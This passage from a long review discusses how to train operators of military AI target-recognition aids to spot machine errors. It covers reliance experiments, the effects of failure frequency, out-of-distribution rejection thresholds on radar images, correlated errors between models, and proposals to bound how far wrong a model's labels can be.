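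Only 25 of the 50 had written the right rules. They scored 62.8 and the others 53.5, but people who spot a pattern in nine examples may also be better at answering questions, so the comparison is not a fair test of the rules. Some wrote rules that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good at questions about musicians. A trainer therefore can't assume that a trainee who has seen five mislabelled carriers on wagons will conclude that wagons are the problem, since he may decide that the aid is bad at carriers. In a computer simulation with learners who always drew the intended conclusion, four examples raised accuracy on small photographs from 91.0% to 96.3%.

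The experiment with people used a simulated AI, whose wrong answers the researchers wrote by hand. They had first examined a leading real model and found "only few and small regions of model error". Trainers may face the same problem with a good recognition aid, since a better model has fewer clear patterns of error to teach and trainers are then more tempted to invent some.

### A debugging exercise without a benefit

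He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, had people look for an AI's faults. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's verdict with ten influential words highlighted and could change their answer. Between two batches of ten reviews, 177 of them did a debugging exercise on eight further reviews. For each one, they corrected the highlights, said whether the AI's verdict was right and immediately learned the correct answer. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

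The exercise did not help. Accuracy in the debugging groups fell from 67% to 63%, while a participant who copied every verdict would have scored 80%. He and colleagues split reliance into two measures:

reliance on the AI = correct advice accepted / correct advice received after a wrong first answer

reliance on oneself = correct first answers kept / correct first answers followed by wrong advice

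The first fell from 0.38 to 0.30 and the second from 0.64 to 0.61. Participants had become less willing to take good advice but no better at resisting bad advice. The order of the eight reviews made no significant difference.

He and colleagues suggest that early exposure to the AI's weaknesses made people underestimate it. But participants thought the AI was right about six times in ten both before and after the exercise. The change between the two batches also did not differ significantly between people who did the exercise and those who did not, so tiredness may explain part of the fall, given that sessions averaged 51 minutes.

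This null result is weak evidence about training on recorded errors, because the researchers picked at random which verdicts in the exercise would be wrong. The highlighted words came from a real model, but the errors followed no pattern that a participant could have learned. The AI was also wrong on four of the eight practice reviews but only two of every ten test reviews.

Other attempts to improve reliance on AI have also had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Various interventions had a positive effect in seven experiments, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so they are weak evidence about trained operators.

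Feedback on the true answers seems to be essential. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes four experiments in which people adjusted their reliance to match an assistant's accuracy only when they learned the true answers. When they didn't, an assistant that was always wrong was as persuasive as one that was always right. A trainer who replays a recorded error must therefore reveal what the vehicle was, which is possible only if the developers identified it when they collected the image.

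### Practising with too many errors

A library of recorded errors makes it easy to fill a training session with them. In service, the aid might be wrong in only 2 of every 100 recommendations. An operator who got used to 20 errors per 100 in training, and keeps rejecting 20, will reject 18 correct recommendations even if she catches both errors, and some of those 18 may have identified real threats.

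Experts who check an AI carefully could have the same problem. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts disagreed with 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and with 10% of the correct outputs. About a quarter of the ratings concerned planted errors. If the experts disagreed at the same rates with an aid that was wrong 2% of the time, they would dispute about 11 outputs in every 100, including ten correct ones.

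An inflated error rate can also make a real warning sign look more reliable than it is. Suppose a label flickers on 80% of the vehicles that the aid gets wrong and 10% of those it gets right. In a course where half the labels are wrong, 89% of flickering labels are wrong, and a trainee will learn to reject any label that flickers. If only 2% of labels are wrong, 14% of flickering labels are wrong. Flickering still makes an error seven times as likely, which justifies a closer look but not rejecting the label outright. Inflated rates do less harm if trainees practise checking a suspicious label before they reject it.

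The error rate people see in a training course may affect their later decisions. In the diagram experiment, participants bid less after seeing more failures in the demonstrations. Anthis and colleagues withheld the results of participants' own attempts until the end, so the lower bids reflected only the demonstrations.

### The lunar lander experiment

Marquez and Ramirez, in *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, tested how failure rates affect pilots. Ten pilots flew the last stage of a moon landing in a large moving simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. A thruster could stick on, which jerked the craft to one side, or the radar could produce noisy readings. The pilots had to notice and identify each failure. In training, half the landings had failures, and all the pilots received feedback. In the 32 test landings, five pilots each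 had 24 failures (75%) and the other five each had eight (25%).

Marquez and Ramirez measured how well the pilots could tell a failure from normal flight:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

Z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A pilot who guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, and so a d′ of zero. Pilots with frequent failures correctly named 92.5% of them and raised false alarms in 14% of normal landings. Pilots with infrequent failures raised false alarms in 19% of normal landings. Their hit rate is 87.5% in the text of the paper but averages about 80% in its table. From the table's averages, d′ is roughly 2.5 for frequent failures and 1.7 for infrequent ones, and the paper's own analysis found a significant difference (p = .048).

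An instructor who tests operators only with frequent failures may therefore overestimate how well they will detect rare ones. Marquez and Ramirez recommend assessing pilots at both high and low rates. Even their low rate was more than ten times the 2% in the example, so detection could drop more in service than it did in their study.

They also measured how much evidence a pilot needed before reporting a failure. Demanding more makes sense when failures are rare. The two groups did not differ significantly on this measure (p = .842), which would fit the idea that pilots kept the expectations they had formed in training. But with five pilots in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The failures were faults in the spacecraft, and the automation was always right, so the experiment is better evidence on how people watch for rare events than on how they treat an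 aid that errs.

An instructor can't use the true error rate throughout a course. At 100 labels an hour and a 2% error rate, a trainee would need ten hours to see 20 errors. If half the labels were wrong, he would see 20 in 24 minutes. A course could begin with short drills containing many errors, which the instructor tells trainees are unrepresentative, and continue with longer sessions at a realistic rate. The instructor would then count rejected correct labels as well as missed errors, since a trainee who rejects everything catches every wrong label.

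### Memorising one model's weaknesses

Training on recorded errors can become outdated when the model is updated. Suppose a recognition aid mislabels 30 of 60 images of vehicles on railway wagons. An operator who learns to reject all its labels on such images avoids 30 errors but loses 30 correct labels. If an update cuts the errors to three, the same habit avoids three errors and loses 57 correct labels. The updated model may also have a new weakness that her training did not cover.

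Developers can reduce this risk by running the whole library through each new version of the model. Errors that persist stay in the course, and images that the new version gets right become examples of correct labels. Stringham and colleagues point out that the choice of model also affects research. Two teams could test the same teaching method on the same questions and reach opposite conclusions because one team's model had more weaknesses to learn than the other's.

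Even with an unchanged model, trainees may learn only the triggers they have seen. The 2021 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues allows a small test of this, because its nine teaching examples covered only nine of the 11 topics. On the other two, taught participants scored 70.9 and untaught ones 72.9. Each figure has a margin of more than ten points, so the experiment could have missed a benefit or a harm from teaching on new topics.

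An army may also not want every operator to see a list of the positions, soils and patterns that defeat a recognition aid, because the list would be as useful to an enemy as to a trainee.

### Combining recorded errors with scripts

Recorded errors and scripts have different strengths, and a trainer can use both in one session. She might take a recorded error in which the model labeled a wagon as a carrier, keep the label's original score and flicker, and schedule it for when a radio call arrives. She can place several recorded errors in one scene to imitate the way they cluster, and surround them with correct labels from similar scenes. Scripts can supply failures that do not come from the model, such as a frozen display or a jammed data link.

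The trainer has to be more careful when she alters a recording. If she replaces the carrier with a tank and keeps the wrong label, she doesn't know whether the model would make this error until she runs it on the altered image. If she skips that check, the error is still scripted, and trainees may give it more weight because it resembles a real failure. Mozannar and colleagues warn that fabricating an AI's answers during teaching can teach people almost any rule about when to rely on it. They were concerned about deliberate manipulation, but a well-meaning trainer could do the same by mistake.

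A recording also can't respond to the trainee. If he turns the camera or asks for a lower pass, the simulator needs a view that nobody filmed. The simulator could instead run the recognition model on rendered images, so that the labels change as the drone moves. Trainees would see different errors depending on where they flew, which is realistic but makes their scores harder to compare.

None of these experiments compared recorded errors with scripted ones, and none used military targets. A direct comparison would have to give both groups the same number of errors, error rate, feedback and time in the simulator. Otherwise, a better result for recorded errors might come from extra practice. Researchers would then test both groups at a realistic error rate and count the wrong labels that operators accepted and the correct ones they rejected. The test should include some triggers new to both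 groups and some from the recorded group's practice. If that group did better only on the familiar triggers, its operators would have learned only a list of the model's weaknesses, and an army would have to pay for a new library and a new course whenever the list changed.

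## Limiting the system instead of relying on training

An army can limit the harm from strange errors even if nobody can anticipate them. It can restrict where crews use the recognition aid, program the software to withhold labels from unfamiliar images, or require a second source before anyone acts on a label. Paul Humphreys's proposal would go further by keeping some models out of service. All these remedies depend on measuring something about the model or the scene, and some measurements work much better than others.

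### Writing down where the aid may be used

In safety engineering, an automated system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is permitted to work. A radar aid's domain might be limited to one radar and frequency band, angles between 25 and 35 degrees, two kinds of ground, a list of 40 vehicles and one version of the software. The domain has to account for two kinds of change. The same objects can look different, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained by day and used at night. The objects themselves can also change, as when an enemy fields a new carrier.

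Software can check most of these limits before it displays a label. The aircraft records the radar's settings and angle for every image, and a map shows the type of ground. The list of vehicles is the exception, because the software would already need the vehicle's true identity to check whether it is on the list.

This exception complicates Shaya's proposal to refer an image to an analyst when its angle is far from the library's, because the software has to check that gap for each candidate vehicle. Suppose the library has 39 vehicles at 60 degrees, but an enemy carrier only at 15. Given an image of the carrier at 60 degrees, the network labels it a truck, as it usually would when a vehicle is missing at that angle. If the software checks only the truck's entry, it finds no gap and accepts the wrong label. If it checks every vehicle in the library, it will refer every image taken at 60 degrees,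 including those of the 39 vehicles it knows. A compromise would be to print "truck" with a note that the software cannot recognise the carrier at this angle.

Engineers also have to decide how large a gap to permit between the training angle and the angle in use. A network trained at 60 degrees got 49.8% right at 45, while one trained at 45 got 41.6% right at 60, so a single limit for all angles would be too loose at some or too strict at others. The images in Shaya's study were taken 15 degrees apart, so the study can't show how much accuracy would drop with a gap of five degrees.

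Limiting a system to approved terrain can hide a background shortcut. In Shaya's scene-change experiment, a tester might reasonably have approved the network for sandstone and bare soil because it did well on held-back images of both. But the background-only network also did well on those images, without seeing the vehicles. The approval would cover a type of ground, but the network may have learned only particular patches of it. Suppose the carriers in the training images stood on coarse gravel at one end of a range and the trucks on fine gravel at the other. A truck that drives to the carriers' end is still on approved terrain, so the system would pass every check, but it may mislabel the truck.

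Testers could check for this by moving the vehicles to other patches of the same terrain. They could also run the background-only and target-only tests, which Shaya says need just two extra training runs per setting. Neither precaution would protect against an adversarial pattern, which an enemy can use at an approved angle on approved ground.

### How software measures unfamiliarity

Software can check the image itself instead of the conditions, and withhold the label if the image is too unlike the training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, most of whom work at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, tested a widely used version on radar images.

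The method uses the numbers that a network computes just before its raw class scores. In their network there were 256 for each image, and images that the network processes in a similar way receive similar numbers. The software first scales each list to the same length:

z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

Here φ(x) is the list of numbers for image x, and ‖φ(x)‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of their squares. If the list were just (3, 4), the length would be 5 and z would be (0.6, 0.8).

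Engineers do this for a reference set of familiar images and find the distance from each one to its k-th nearest neighbour in the set. They sort these distances and choose a threshold T that a small share of them exceeds. With 10,000 reference images and a share of 1%, T is the 9,900th distance in ascending order. For a new image, the rule is:

reject x if ‖z − z⁽ᵏ⁾‖ > T

z⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th nearest reference image. Suppose k is 1 and the nearest reference image is at (0.8, 0.6). The distance is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28. If T is 0.2, the software withholds the label.

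The threshold sets the share of familiar images the software will reject, about 1% here, but it does not guarantee how many unfamiliar ones will be rejected. Its advantage is that it does not depend on what people notice. A type of soil that no operator would think relevant could still push an image away from the reference set. But the distances are calculated from numbers the network computes, so if the network has learned features of the ground, the distances will partly measure the ground.

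### What rejection catches in radar images

Rainey and colleagues trained 50 copies of a network on simulated radar images of ten MSTAR vehicles, adding heavy noise so that the networks would perform better on real images. They then examined four copies that differed in accuracy. The ranges below cover those four, with k set to 1.

| Test images | Rejected | Accuracy on accepted images | Accuracy on rejected images |
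|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the training noise | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% | 69–83% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 83–99.9% | 92–98% |
| Real radar, similar angles | 16–32% | 76–92% | 52–78% |
| Real radar, about 30 degrees | 82–96% | 36–100% | 25–80% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | n/a | n/a |
| Random noise | 100% | n/a | n/a |

The perfect results in the last two rows are of little use to an army, since nobody will feed a radar aid photographs of small objects. The real radar images are a better test. They show the same ten vehicles as the training images, so rejection is useful only if it removes wrong labels. Two rates measure this:

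errors caught = wrong labels rejected / all wrong labels

false rejections = correct labels rejected / all correct labels

The most accurate of the four networks mislabelled 172 of 1,345 images at the similar angles. The software rejected 96 of those errors (56%), along with 336 of the 1,173 correct labels (29%). The error rate among the labels left on the screen would have fallen from 12.8% to 8.3%, but the software would have withheld almost a third of all labels, most of them correct. Across the four networks, it rejected 23% to 56% of errors and 14% to 29% of correct labels.

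At 30 degrees, the software rejected 88% of the images from one network, which was right on only 26% of all the images, and 96% from another, which was right on 81%. Rejection removed 75 wrong labels and 25 correct ones from the first network, and 22 wrong and 87 correct from the second. An engineer who saw only the rejection rates could not have told which network to keep using. The sample was small, at 114 images of two vehicles, but the share of images accepted at this angle was also unrelated to accuracy across all 50 networks.

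Rainey and colleagues conclude that measuring how unfamiliar an image is cannot replace measuring accuracy, because networks can often handle images unlike their training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue more generally against unfamiliarity scores in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. An image can differ greatly from the training data and still show a known class, or closely resemble the training data and show a new one. They argue that larger models and more data do not remove the resulting errors.

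A fielded aid trained on real images might do better, since the networks in this experiment were trained on simulated images and tested on real ones. Rainey and colleagues mention similar results with a second method but have not published the details.

### New vehicles and new ground

Much of the research on rejection in radar is about vehicles missing from the training data. *A Comprehensive Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition in SAR Targets*, by Gao, Huang and colleagues, for example, presents rejection as a response to the constant appearance of new categories. Rainey and colleagues did not test any unknown vehicles, so their rejection rates do not cover this case.

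*JointHRRP-Net* (2026) reports results on unknown targets for a network that works on range profiles, which record the strength of the echo along the radar's line of sight and contain no picture. Under more than one kind of jamming at once, the system accepted 99.75% of known targets. Its AUROC for unknown targets was 90.53%. This is the chance that the software rates a randomly chosen unknown target as less familiar than a randomly chosen known one, so guessing would score 50%. AUROC does not measure the share of unknown targets that the system rejects, so a system with a high AUROC can still accept many of them.

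Tests on photographs and handwritten digits show that a recognition system can accept many unknown images even when it has a threshold for rejecting them. In *TriScore* (2026), the nearest-neighbour method had an average AUROC of about 85% on classes held out of training. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, it also accepted 49% of unknown ones, and TriScore's own method accepted 50%. Most methods did far better on digits than on photographs, so an average from one collection is a poor guide to performance on another.

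A threshold may also become less accurate as more new kinds of target appear, according to *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024), which adds that an army can't keep recalibrating it on a battlefield where nobody knows which kinds to expect. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023), however, reports that networks trained with examples from outside their classes could reliably detect other unfamiliar inputs, whether these differed slightly or greatly from the known classes.

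No published radar study seems to have tested whether one threshold catches both an unknown vehicle and a known vehicle on new ground. Experiments with photographs suggest that the ground can interfere with both. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021), networks learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds using photographs in which 70% of the birds appeared against the matching background. A threshold that accepted 95% of known images also accepted 74% of unknown images that shared a training background and 37% of those that did not.

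*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) also describes the opposite error, in which a network has low confidence in a known object because its background is unusual. An enemy's new carrier on familiar gravel might therefore pass as a known vehicle, while the army's own truck is rejected on unfamiliar soil. Rejecting the truck may still be sensible, because a label in a new scene is often wrong. But an operator who assumes that "unfamiliar" refers to the vehicle will wrongly conclude that the truck is of an unknown type.

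Their remedy is to look for exceptions in the training data. The software averages the numbers for each class, then finds training images that lie closer to another class's average. For example, trucks photographed on gravel might lie closer to the average for carriers. The software gives these exceptions their own average and measures a new image's distance to the nearest average. On several collections of photographs, AUROC was 4.7% higher and the share of unknown images accepted was 9.3% lower than with the next best method. The remedy would probably help less if every truck in the training data stood on grass, because there would be no exceptions to find.

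Rejection has another weakness when the aid has to find vehicles as well as name them. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that the usual measures, including AUROC, do not show when a detector fails to detect an unknown object. If the aid draws no box around a new carrier, the operator gets no warning that anything unfamiliar is there.

### A second source that may share the error

An army can also require confirmation from another sensor, or from an analyst, before a crew acts on a label. If two models are each wrong on 10% of vehicles and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1%. The general formula is:

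P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

p is each model's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.5, both models are wrong on 5.5% of vehicles. They also disagree less often, on 9% of vehicles instead of 18%, so a crew could easily mistake the correlation for reliability.

Models trained on similar data may fail together, because they can learn the same shortcuts and their training data can lack the same vehicles. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports correlated errors among models with similar designs or inputs. The classifiers that Alcorn and colleagues tested on unusual poses also failed together.

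Shaya's results allow a rough estimate for radar. In new scenes, ConvNeXt was wrong on 77.2% of full images and SARATR-X on 83.2%. These figures total 160.4%, so both networks must have been wrong on at least 60.4% of the images, even though ConvNeXt had first trained on photographs and SARATR-X on radar. The networks may often have given different wrong labels, which would have alerted a crew, but Shaya did not publish how often they agreed.

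*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when language models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

Errors may become more correlated as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they were more accurate or came from the same developer. One pair with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. These are text models answering questions, so the percentages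 may not apply to target recognition, but recognition models trained on the same few image collections could follow the same pattern.

A second sensor is a better check than a second model on the same image, because radar does not record the colours of a printed pattern that fools a camera. But the two sensors' models can still make the same errors. If an army photographed its carriers on gravel and flew the radar over them on the same day, both models could learn to recognise the gravel instead of the carriers. The developers would need to collect the two sensors' training images at different sites, then test both models on the same new vehicles and count how often they give the same wrong label.

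To judge independently, an analyst should name the vehicle before he sees the aid's label, because a wrong suggestion can change what he sees. He also needs an image in which he can recognise the vehicle, which rules out many radar images. Even when confirmation is good, a crew that acts only when two sources agree will lose some correct labels. If the sources are independent and each is right 90% of the time, both will be right on only 81% of vehicles.

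### Deploying only models with bounded strangeness

All these remedies leave the model itself unchanged. Humphreys suggested judging models by how far wrong they can be, as well as by how often. Researchers would ask people how similar various objects are and turn their answers into distances. A carrier might be 1 unit from a truck and 8 from a fishing boat. They would then accept a model only if:

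D(g(X), y(X)) ≤ δ for every input X

g(X) is the model's answer, y(X) is the right answer, D is the distance between them, and δ is the greatest distance that the experts in the field will tolerate. With δ set at 3, a model could call the carrier a truck but never a fishing boat. Humphreys meant this as a standard for when a model's answers justify belief. Rathkopf and Heinrichs turn it into an ethical rule, that hospitals should deploy only medical models that meet it, and then raise two objections.

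One problem is that no finite test can prove the bound. A tester can report that no answer so far was further out than δ, but the next input may produce one that is. As with rare triggers, a clean test only limits how common strange answers can be, and only if the vehicles seen in service resemble those in the test images. An enemy with an adversarial pattern will try to prevent that resemblance. Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that the rule differs much from current practice, in which developers test their models rigorously and strange errors still surprise them.

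Engineers could try to avoid the problem by limiting the aid's possible labels instead of testing its inputs. An aid limited to "carrier", "truck" and "bus" can't label anything a "fishing boat", but it can still label a boulder a "carrier". The restriction would therefore bound the aid's errors only if every object in view belonged to one of those three classes.

The other objection is that the rule may discard a better model. Suppose one model makes 100 errors per 10,000 vehicles, ten of them strange, and another makes 500, none of them strange. The rule would select the second. Rathkopf and Heinrichs think this is hard to justify where accuracy adds more to the value of a judgement than avoiding strange errors does.

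For weapons, how much an error matters depends on what it leads to. A carrier labelled as a fishing boat goes unreported, as it would if the aid had missed it. A bus labelled as a carrier may draw fire, yet people who judged similarity by shape might rate the two as close and allow the error. An army that wanted to limit how far a model's labels could be from the correct ones would do better to base those distances on the harm each confusion could cause. It still could not prove that a model never exceeded the limit, but it could stop developers from treating a mislabelled bus as a minor error.

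### What the operator has to do when the software stops

A system can cross a written limit in the middle of a mission. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes an autonomous car that takes a tunnel because the bridge on its route has closed. A drone might similarly divert around a storm and arrive over a town when its aid is approved only for open country. The aid should then stop labelling, and the operator has to identify vehicles herself just as her plan has changed. If she has the authority to switch the aid back on, she needs to know what evidence would justify it.

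When the software rejects an image, the operator has to identify the vehicle without assuming that the withheld label was wrong. For the most accurate of Rainey and colleagues' four networks, 78% of the rejected real images at familiar angles had a correct label. An operator who can reveal the labels may discover this and start revealing every one, which would defeat the purpose of withholding them. People can also rely too heavily on a warning system when it gives no warning, so she may relax whenever the software accepts an image, even though 8% of the accepted labels were wrong.

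When two sensors disagree, the operator needs a rule for what to do next, such as asking for another pass from a different direction. Choosing the label with the higher confidence score would be a poor rule if the two models calculate their scores differently.

Scripted failures work much better for this practice than for training on strange errors. A trainer knows exactly what a rejection or a disagreement looks like on the screen, because engineers designed it, and she can make one appear when the operator is busy. To show realistic rates and mistakes, she would need to run the actual rejection software on recorded images. She should include correct labels that the software rejects and wrong ones that it accepts. She should also include a vehicle that both sensors mislabel in the same way, since an operator who has practised only disagreements may assume that a label is correct whenever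 the sensors agree.
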